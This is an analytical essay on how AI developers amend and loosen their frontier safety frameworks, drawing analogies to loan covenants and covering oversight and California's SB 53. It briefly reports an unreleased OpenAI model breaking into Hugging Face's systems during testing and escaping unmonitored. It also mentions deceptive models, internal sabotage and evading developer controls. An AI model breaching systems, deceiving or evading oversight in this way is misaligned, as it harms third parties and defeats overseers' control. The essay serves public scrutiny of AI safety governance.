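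Outside review has since produced at least one public disagreement. METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published its findings as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had a private version of the report and a great deal of other confidential data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

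In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of its newer documents, Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it, but no similar rule covers the policy itself. The company keeps goals on a public page after it has completed or substantially changed them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of its target.

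### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. After safeguards, the risk in every area had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release a model, and high or lower for it to continue developing one.

The April 2025 revision, which also introduced the competitor clause, reduced the four ratings to two, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. These duties now apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research and left persuasion to its other policies, so a very persuasive model no longer triggers any duty under the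 framework. However, OpenAI also gave AI self-improvement its own category, and it now prepares separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. It had found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. During a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

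OpenAI's first changes made its work slower and more expensive, although a developer that rewrites its rules just as a model approaches the highest threshold invites suspicion. The company paused about two weeks of training and held back its largest run. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they require. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents these measures as a response to the two events.

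OpenAI also applied the old threshold before replacing it. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, which required stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any leading training run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework that would make this practice a rule. Until it publishes the new text, outsiders cannot tell which August measures will become lasting duties and which older duties will disappear.

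### Telling repair from dilution

When Marlow's lenders accept a looser limit, their vote is reasonable evidence that the change is worth the risk, at least to them. A developer's amendment comes with no such evidence, so outsiders have to judge it in other ways. Five questions help distinguish a repair, which makes a rule work better, from a dilution, which makes it easier to satisfy.

- When did the change come, and would the old rule have delayed a release or made it more expensive?
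- Does the developer now have to do more or less?
- Would the stated reason still be convincing if the developer had been able to meet the old rule easily?
- Did the developer add something else that protects against the same danger?
- Who approved the change, and could anyone with different interests have refused?

An amendment made just before a release may fix a real fault, because staff read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. The borrowers Denis and Wang studied likewise renegotiated partly because they were near their limits, and their lenders mostly agreed.

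Anthropic loosened its testing commitment on 15 October 2024 by extending the interval to six months, and released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later. The old rule would probably have required another round of tests at most. Anthropic had been three days late under that rule, which a two-week grace period would have covered, but it gave itself about three extra months.

Anthropic doubled the interval between tests mainly because it had found that the shorter one pushed teams to repeat tests quickly instead of improving them. A company that met every deadline could fairly make the same complaint. Anthropic also kept the requirement to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it added a duty to argue that each model was well short of the thresholds. The change looks mostly like a repair, but a finished model can now improve for twice as long before anyone has to examine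 it thoroughly.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard by excluding insiders from the threats it covers. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The changelog lists no extra protection in return.

Anthropic argued that the danger at Level 3 came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It said they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak than through theft, which few employees would be able to carry out. For AI research, it was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from within.

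The argument about theft is incomplete because an insider who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone with enough computing power could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall a published copy. The small number of capable insiders makes such a theft less likely but no less harmful. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording by 22 May. If it couldn't, the amendment allowed it to release the model on time without breaking its policy. Of the three changes, this one looks most like dilution, even if Anthropic was right that the money was better spent on jailbreaks.

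The July 2026 change concerning the 200 readers came shortly before Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rather than before a particular release. Anthropic said that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company. The reason is believable, and other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions.

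Anthropic's revision fixed a real problem with confidentiality but weakened a useful check. Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version is misleading. Because the number of those readers is fixed at 200, they will make up a smaller share of the staff as the company grows, and the policy doesn't specify who they will be. In the same revision Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction, but it noted that its previous report had already done this, so the promise required nothing new. The trust's power to request an outside review, added ten weeks earlier, does more to make up for the weaker check, because the reviewer sees nearly everything.

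The question about approval has the same answer in all three cases. Anthropic's board approved the change after consulting the trust. That question would settle most of the matter for a loan, but for a safety framework it does not distinguish one change from another. The answers to the other four questions depend heavily on the developer's own account of its reasons.

### Can a promise be a commitment if its maker can change it?

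Critics on LessWrong objected to the word "commitment" more than to any one amendment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 revision, quotes the company as saying it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The following May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) again described the policy as "a public commitment" of this kind. Nine months later the company withdrew the central part of it. The critics argue that if Anthropic could do that once the promise became burdensome, it had only been describing its intentions at the time.

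Their complaint is that people may have relied on the promise. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic because of it, or decided that a law was less urgent. That person can't easily reverse the decision after the company amends the promise. A lender in the same position would have received a fee, or at least a chance to refuse.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A careful reader of the whole document would have known this. But he admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, which is much the same point made by the earlier LessWrong post that accused Anthropic of misleading presentation. The two sides therefore agree on much of what the document allowed, but disagree about whether Anthropic was responsible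 for what people believed.

Anthropic bears a good part of that responsibility. It chose the word "commitment" and put it in the opening summary, where most readers would see it, but placed the rules for changing the policy much later.

Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic retreat openly from a promise than leave in place one it wouldn't keep. That is a strong argument for amending the policy in 2026, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Anthropic had promised too much in 2025. A company that honestly corrects an overstatement may still owe something to the people who believed it.

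The loan evidence weakens the broadest version of the criticism. Borrowers and lenders change the terms of over 90 percent of longer loans, yet lenders still consider the original terms worth negotiating. Lenders count on having a say in any change, not on the terms staying the same. So a promise can be open to amendment and still bind the person who made it, as long as that person can't amend it alone.

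Contract lawyers call a promise "illusory" if its maker is free to ignore it. Anthropic's policy is somewhat stronger, because to change it the company has to persuade its board, consult the trust and publish the new text. The embarrassment and delay this creates may sometimes be enough to protect a mildly inconvenient rule, but they are less likely to protect one that would hold back an important model.

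The required notice has also become shorter. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to publish each change before it took effect, whereas the current one allows publication on the same day. A longer notice period would answer some of the criticism without giving outsiders a vote. If every loosening had needed 90 days' notice, the exclusion of insiders would have taken effect on 12 August 2025, and Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the earlier wording or wait. The rule would also slow repairs, so it should exempt changes that add protection. Someone would then have to decide which changes qualified, and a revision like that of October 2024, which loosened some duties and added others, would be hard to classify.

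A developer may also hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is evidence against critics' expectation that the company would never stop without a binding rule. But rivals and governments could not have planned on it, and Anthropic can end it without amending any commitment.

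## How the test itself is loosened

Marlow's lenders could refuse every amendment and still lose much of their protection. Their limit of 6.0 applies to the ratio of debt to EBITDA, and the loan contract defines EBITDA. If the definition lets Marlow count more things as profit, the company can pass the test in much weaker financial condition. A developer can loosen a capability threshold in a similar way, with less risk that anyone will notice, because there is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous ability.

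### Savings that count before they happen

An add-back is an amount that the contract lets a borrower add to its EBITDA before calculating the ratio. Some add-backs are sensible. If a warehouse fire costs Marlow $5 million, lenders estimating next year's profit should probably ignore that loss.

After its large customer leaves, Marlow has an EBITDA of 80 million and a ratio of 6.25. The finance director reads the definition again and finds three items she can add:

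- 9 million a year that Marlow expects to save by closing a factory, which is still open
- 4 million in severance pay that it has charged against this year's profit
- 2 million in fees that it pays its private equity owner

These add up to 15 million, so EBITDA becomes 95 million and the ratio falls to 500 ÷ 95 = 5.26. Marlow is no longer in breach, although it has no more cash than before. It needed only about 3.3 million of add-backs to pass. With all 15 million, its unadjusted EBITDA could fall to about 68 million, an unadjusted ratio of 7.3, before the adjusted ratio reached the limit.

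The rating agency S&P Global would reject most of these adjustments. It treats restructuring as an ordinary cost because most companies have to restructure occasionally to stay competitive. It also counts fees paid to owners as a cost because the company pays them in cash. It rarely accepts all the savings managers expect.

Add-backs can also loosen other parts of the contract, because many of its limits on spending and borrowing depend on EBITDA, as S&P Global Ratings (2022) pointed out. If Marlow may take on extra debt equal to half its EBITDA, the same add-backs that hide its trouble raise that limit from 40 million to 47.5 million.

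Lenders know this and can set a lower limit or cap the add-backs, but how often they succeed seems to vary a lot. According to Thomson Reuters, add-backs for cost savings appeared in 20 to 55 percent of deals, depending on the quarter, between early 2023 and early 2025. Few were uncapped, but high caps and long deadlines for achieving the savings left borrowers plenty of room.

### Profits promised and profits earned

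S&P regularly compares the profits companies projected when selling a loan with the profits they later reported. Its March 2024 study covers 209 deals from 2015 to 2020. The projections include add-backs, and the debt figures are net of cash.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that missed their EBITDA projection | 95% | 84% |
| Median shortfall in EBITDA | 34% | 35% |
| Median projected ratio of debt to EBITDA | 4.4 | 3.6 |
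| Median actual ratio | 6.7 | 6.4 |

In a larger sample of 604 deals, add-backs averaged 29 percent of the EBITDA that companies presented to investors. At that rate, Marlow's 80 million would become about 113 million and its ratio would be 4.4.

The shortfall reflects more than add-backs. S&P Global can't separate savings that never arrived from lost customers or failed expansion plans. S&P Global also compares an adjusted projection with an unadjusted result, so some gap was likely. But one-off costs should mostly have dropped out by the second year, and the median shortfall didn't shrink. The pandemic doesn't fully explain the shortfall either, because companies that borrowed in 2015 missed their 2016 projections by a median of 33 percent.

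Deals with larger add-backs also tended to miss their forecasts by more. In deals where the debt ratio ended up more than 5 above the forecast, add-backs had made up about twice the share of projected EBITDA as in deals that missed by less than 1. This doesn't prove that add-backs caused the misses, because weak companies may need more add-backs to sell their loans. But lenders should still treat a heavily adjusted figure as a warning.

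The size of the adjustment depends partly on who makes it. Among private equity firms with at least four deals in the sample, add-backs averaged 44 percent of projected EBITDA for the ten most aggressive and 16 percent for the ten most cautious. A gap that wide suggests that firms have a good deal of discretion, though the two groups may have bought different kinds of business. Little has changed since. Koeppel (2026), a lawyer summarising S&P's latest survey, reports that only 8 percent of companies beat their first-year projection.

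Covenant-lite lending also removes a way of checking the add-backs. S&P notes that without a quarterly test, investors don't receive the compliance certificates that might show which of the promised savings a company has achieved.

### Exceptions, and tests that switch off

A contract can also exempt some of the borrower's actions from a restriction. Ivashina and Vallée (2020), in *Weak Credit Covenants*, distinguish two kinds of exemption. A carve-out exempts a type of action, whatever its size. A deductible, which lenders usually call a basket, exempts actions up to a set amount. When investors bought the restaurant chain Outback Steakhouse in 2007, its loan contract restricted new debt but included a basket that allowed up to 100 million dollars of it. Another basket let the company pledge up to 40 million dollars of collateral to new lenders.

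One study of loan contracts from 2011 to 2016 found carve-outs in almost all of them. The average contract had 79 carve-outs and allowed twelve changes to the standard definition of EBITDA. In a later Outback contract, the definition of EBITDA takes up 1,733 words.

Baskets for new debt averaged more than 2.3 times EBITDA. With a basket of that size and no maintenance covenant, Marlow could have raised its debt from the original 5.0 times EBITDA to 7.3 times without asking anyone. Across the market, 56 percent of borrowers began with debt above 5 times EBITDA, but 72 percent could have exceeded that level by using their baskets.

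The number of exemptions is a crude measure of how weak a contract is, since some are harmless and others overlap. So Ivashina and Vallée looked at how investors reacted in June 2017, when the clothing retailer J. Crew was using exemptions in its contract to borrow against brand rights that had previously secured its loans. Other companies' loans also fell in price, by about half a percentage point where the contracts had the most exemptions, while shares in companies with many exemptions rose. Investors had apparently underestimated how much the existing contracts allowed borrowers to do.

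The third way to loosen a test is to apply it only some of the time, as springing covenants do for credit lines. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, banks agreed to these covenants as conditions improved for borrowers, and whether the test applies depends on the amount drawn on the test date itself.

Suppose Marlow has a credit line of 50 million, and the banks can test its ratio only if it has drawn more than 40 percent of the line, or 20 million, at the end of a quarter. It draws 30 million in February, repays 11 million on 30 March, and owes 19 million when the quarter ends the next day. The banks cannot test its ratio, however bad it is, and Marlow can draw the money again in April. The banks may not mind much, since they are owed only 19 million. The funds that lent the other 500 million have more reason to worry. Proskauer explains that a breach gives them no claim of their own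 until the banks have demanded repayment.

Anthropic's policy has a conditional test of this sort. Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new public model only if it decides that the model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. A slightly better model might not qualify, but the regular reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, so its analysis would be delayed only until the next report.

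### A trigger becomes a checkpoint

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its only numerical threshold, the one for models that could copy themselves, into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would now run further tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. A loan would change in the same way if a ratio above 6.0 obliged Marlow only to commission a report from its accountants.

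Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the abilities in question did not call for Level 3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. That ability may well be the more important danger, but it is harder to measure than a success rate on a list of tasks.

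The same revision removed the sixfold safety buffer, which had worked together with the fourfold testing rule. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the evaluation triggers at 100, and a model that passes at 99 can grow to 396, still below 600, before its next test. With a twofold buffer, the evaluation triggers at 300, and a model that passes at 299 can reach 1,196 before its next test.

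Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's performance. A margin that nobody can calculate reliably offers little protection. But Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving smoothly, whereas a buffer matters most when they jump suddenly. Anthropic also accepted that it might need numerical predictions in future.

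Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic both makes this case and decides whether it is good enough. That weakens a rule that otherwise looks stricter than the old one, since failing a particular set of tasks is no longer enough to clear a model.

### One threshold, redefined three times

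The threshold for AI research has changed most. It covers models that could speed up AI development, perhaps so much that safeguards against every other danger would fall behind.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Higher threshold: dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
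| 3.0, February 2026 | A single threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities, not just researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, but AI assistance that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not count |

On 10 February 2026, while the lower threshold was still in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published the sabotage risk report it had promised, despite this finding.

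Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the remaining threshold was essentially the old higher one. Anthropic also no longer promised an affirmative case, though its risk reports may include some of the same analysis. It therefore no longer had to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher, at a time when that had become difficult to deny with confidence. The equivalent for Marlow would be its lenders dropping a limit of 6.0 and keeping one of 8.0 in a year when nobody could agree whether the ratio was 5.9 or 6.1.

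The next two revisions settled what "doubling" meant. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and their efficiency at using it each year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which requires a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

This is why doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If AI tools doubled the rate at which efficiency improves, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year. With computing power still growing threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. With computing power growing at its usual rate, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, three times its normal rate, for Anthropic's models to cross the threshold.

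To apply the test, Anthropic must estimate the current rate of progress and compare it with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also judge whether AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, could plausibly account for much of the difference. The more AI contributes to research, the further back Anthropic has to look for a period when AI gave little help. Marlow's finance director, by comparison, needs only two numbers from her accounts, and even those can be disputed.

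The July revision excludes a case that could easily arise. Suppose a chip shortage would slow progress to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate from what it would have been, but the threshold is not crossed because the overall rate is unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway progress, and here the trend might just continue. But if the shortage ended and the tools still doubled the rate, progress could reach 81-fold a year without any improvement in the model.

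A model also crosses the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. This test depends on what the model can do, so a chip shortage would not hide a crossing, but the bar is very high.

Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification and the July one as a response to questions raised in discussion. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both explanations are believable, and both readings fit the aim of detecting a dramatic acceleration, but each time the wording allowed two interpretations, Anthropic chose the one that was harder to meet.

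Not every change went in that direction. Version 3.0 added a category for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, and it now covers those that could do as much harm as COVID-19. But the model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, whereas significant help to an expert team used to be enough. Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, in effect carving them out of the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

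### The incentive not to find out

A developer that says a model has crossed a threshold pays for the safeguards straight away, but if it wrongly decides that the model hasn't crossed it, other people may suffer most of the harm.

Suppose the delay from adding safeguards to a model would cost its developer $200 million. If the model is over the threshold and the developer releases it without safeguards, the expected harm is $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion. The developer expects to save money by adding safeguards only if it thinks the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 20 percent ($200 million ÷ $1 billion). For society as a whole, the safeguards are worth adding once that chance is above 2 percent ($200 million ÷ $10 billion).

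When a threshold is subjective, a developer can reach the more convenient answer without anyone lying. If the evidence supports any figure from 10 to 30 percent, a team under pressure to release can settle on 15 and sincerely believe it, and no outsider can show that the right figure was 25.

According to Williams and Freund, this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. Version 3.0 weakens the incentive by making a crossing less costly. If declaring the threshold crossed cost the developer only 20 million, its break-even point would fall to 2 percent, the same as society's. A threshold with milder consequences may produce more candid reports, but it also gives less protection once the report is out. Marlow would have no reason to look for add-backs if a breach had no consequences, and its lenders would have little use for the covenant except as information.

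The other remedy is to let someone outside the company make the final judgement, which Anthropic's outside reviewers cannot do. Still, developers sometimes admit crossing a threshold even when it is against their interests, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### How measurable the frameworks are

Anthropic's changes are easy to trace partly because its early policy contained numbers and the company keeps a public changelog. If a framework never had numbers, outsiders have much less to compare.

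*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, rates how much twelve frameworks specify. The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every developer on every criterion and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

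They also calculated that a developer that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent overall.

| Area | Imaginary developer with the best practices | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Even the best practice is weakest in the area that includes thresholds. The SaferAI researchers wanted each developer to state a risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a given amount of harm that it would accept. The developer should then set a measurable level of danger at which its safeguards must reach a measurable strength. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The researchers argue that an explicit tolerance would make any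 later weakening visible.

The scores measure whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good the commitment is or how the company behaves. Scoring involves judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They published in December 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0. Even so, the company that has most visibly loosened its tests started with the most specific framework, so the number of recorded changes is a poor way to rank developers.

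### When a new test is better than the old one

Anthropic's general defence of its changes is that fixed tests quickly become outdated. It argues that a test written in advance may miss a new kind of risk, or raise a false alarm because it is stricter than the danger requires. Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that the company thought it impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand.

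Lending offers some support for this, since lenders improved their tests when they moved from net worth to cash flow. Marlow's lenders would gain nothing by keeping a poor measure just because it was in the original contract.

This defence is a good reason to replace a stale list of tasks with better ones that measure the same ability, but a weaker reason to raise the level of ability that counts. The entry-level researcher threshold was hard to judge, but Anthropic replaced it with one that requires estimates of the whole field's progress, which is unlikely to be any easier to judge. A better argument for that change is that a model able to do a junior researcher's job may not be very dangerous. Anthropic could make that argument openly, and outsiders could then dispute it.

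A developer could also report results under both the old and new definitions for a year after changing a threshold, as a borrower might show its EBITDA with and without add-backs. Anthropic would then have had to keep stating whether its newest models could do an entry-level researcher's work, although the answer no longer triggered any duty. The judgement would be just as subjective, but readers could see when it changed from no to yes.

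## Who can enforce a safety commitment, and which ones have been kept

A developer can break its promises without changing its framework or loosening any threshold. If Marlow broke a covenant, its lenders would probably learn of it within a quarter, because they receive the accounts, and their contract would let them act on it. Outsiders can usually check an AI company's promises only against what the company chooses to publish. Until January 2026, no American law specifically required developers to keep their promises about catastrophic risk.

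### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of the voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting in July 2023. Seven companies signed that month, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

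The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

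The score for labelling is too generous, because half the companies made no images or sound and mostly got the points by default. The score for protecting weights may be too harsh. A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67 percent on this commitment, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

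A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell those models. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already suited the commitments better. They blame much of the uncertainty on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the companies, whereas Marlow's lenders would have required a compliance certificate with any covenant.

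### Lapses, and what the companies replied

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the framework they promised. A missing document is the easiest lapse to prove, because most others depend on how one reads the promise.

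xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what followed. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, objects that a model acting on its own in a computer system may be more dangerous when it lies. A later Grok model scored 49 percent, just within the limit. Because xAI had chosen a number, anyone could see the breach, or at least see that the company needed an excuse.

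Google's case is harder to judge. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. It later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model since the update. If so, people used a new model for seven days without a report on it. Google may still have tested it properly, but outsiders had no way to check.

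In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving a fifth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike and said the company had a lot more to do. The pledge should have been easy to measure, but it lacked the yearly minimum a lender would have asked for. OpenAI had until 2027 and could have provided most of the computing power late, so a slow start alone didn't break the pledge.

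### The promise Anthropic kept in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Level 3 safeguards. This is the clearest case of a developer taking a burdensome step because its framework called for it. Anthropic called the step a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But its policy already required it to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, so Anthropic was keeping an existing commitment.

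Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes two groups of measures. To prevent misuse, separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic also paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks and used the results to retrain the classifiers. To prevent theft, it introduced more than a hundred security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

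It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights are large. If they took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these safeguards, because it could still rule out the danger for that model. So it applied the threshold to each model separately instead of using the safeguards for both.

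Anthropic kept a slightly weaker promise than the one it had made, because it had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The safeguards were also ready in time, so we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have held the model back for a year if they hadn't been. But it did accept the burden while the evidence was unclear, and no law or outside body made it do so. Karnofsky believes other teams would not have cooperated without the policy. Although he works at Anthropic, his view is the best available evidence that a safety framework has changed what a company did.

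### Enforcement from inside

Rost uses Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which helps compare the possible enforcers. The test requires that someone can see what the company did, and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

A board can do all of this in principle, since it can ask for any document and dismiss the chief executive, but few frameworks explain how it would find out that something was wrong. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and Anthropic scored highest, with 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company may have a risk executive or internal auditors without mentioning them in its framework, but then outsiders can't count on them.

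Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of the directors, which matters more than its right to be consulted. Choosing directors is a blunt way to enforce a safety policy. The trust could replace directors who allowed a bad release, but by then the model would be in use.

Employees often have the best evidence, and since January 2026 California law has protected those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

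Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and show the reports to directors every quarter. An engineer who works on something else and sees a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Either way, the employee can report a breach but can't sue over it.

### What California's law punishes

A large developer that violates its own framework breaks California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the attorney general can sue, so anyone else who suspects a breach can only send him a complaint.

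The law also creates something like Marlow's compliance certificate. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But the developer may propose another reasonable schedule, and the law gives the office no power to reject the summary or stop the work.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and did $50 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would not have to report it unless the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls. The model would also have to have deceived the developer outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk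 of catastrophe.

A developer may also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. That is more lenient than Anthropic's policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect. A looser framework wouldn't obviously excuse an earlier breach, but it would permit the same conduct from then on.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of a $200 million delay, safeguards were worth their cost to the developer only if the chance that the model was over the threshold exceeded 20 percent. The table shows how a fine would change that figure if the state were certain to impose it whenever the developer released a model over the threshold without safeguards.

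| Fine | Chance above which safeguards pay for the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| $1 million | 19.98% |
| $600 million | 12.5% |
| $9 billion | 2%, the same as for society |

An actual fine would be less certain and have less effect. A prosecutor might count several violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as one is legally unclear. If the law changes behaviour, it probably does so mainly through publicity and the trouble of defending a case.

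### Three accusations against OpenAI

California's AI safety law had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

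Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same passage and found it unambiguous. Courts interpreting an unclear contract sometimes favour the side that didn't write it. No court seems to have ruled on a safety framework, so it is unknown whether courts would treat one the same way. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

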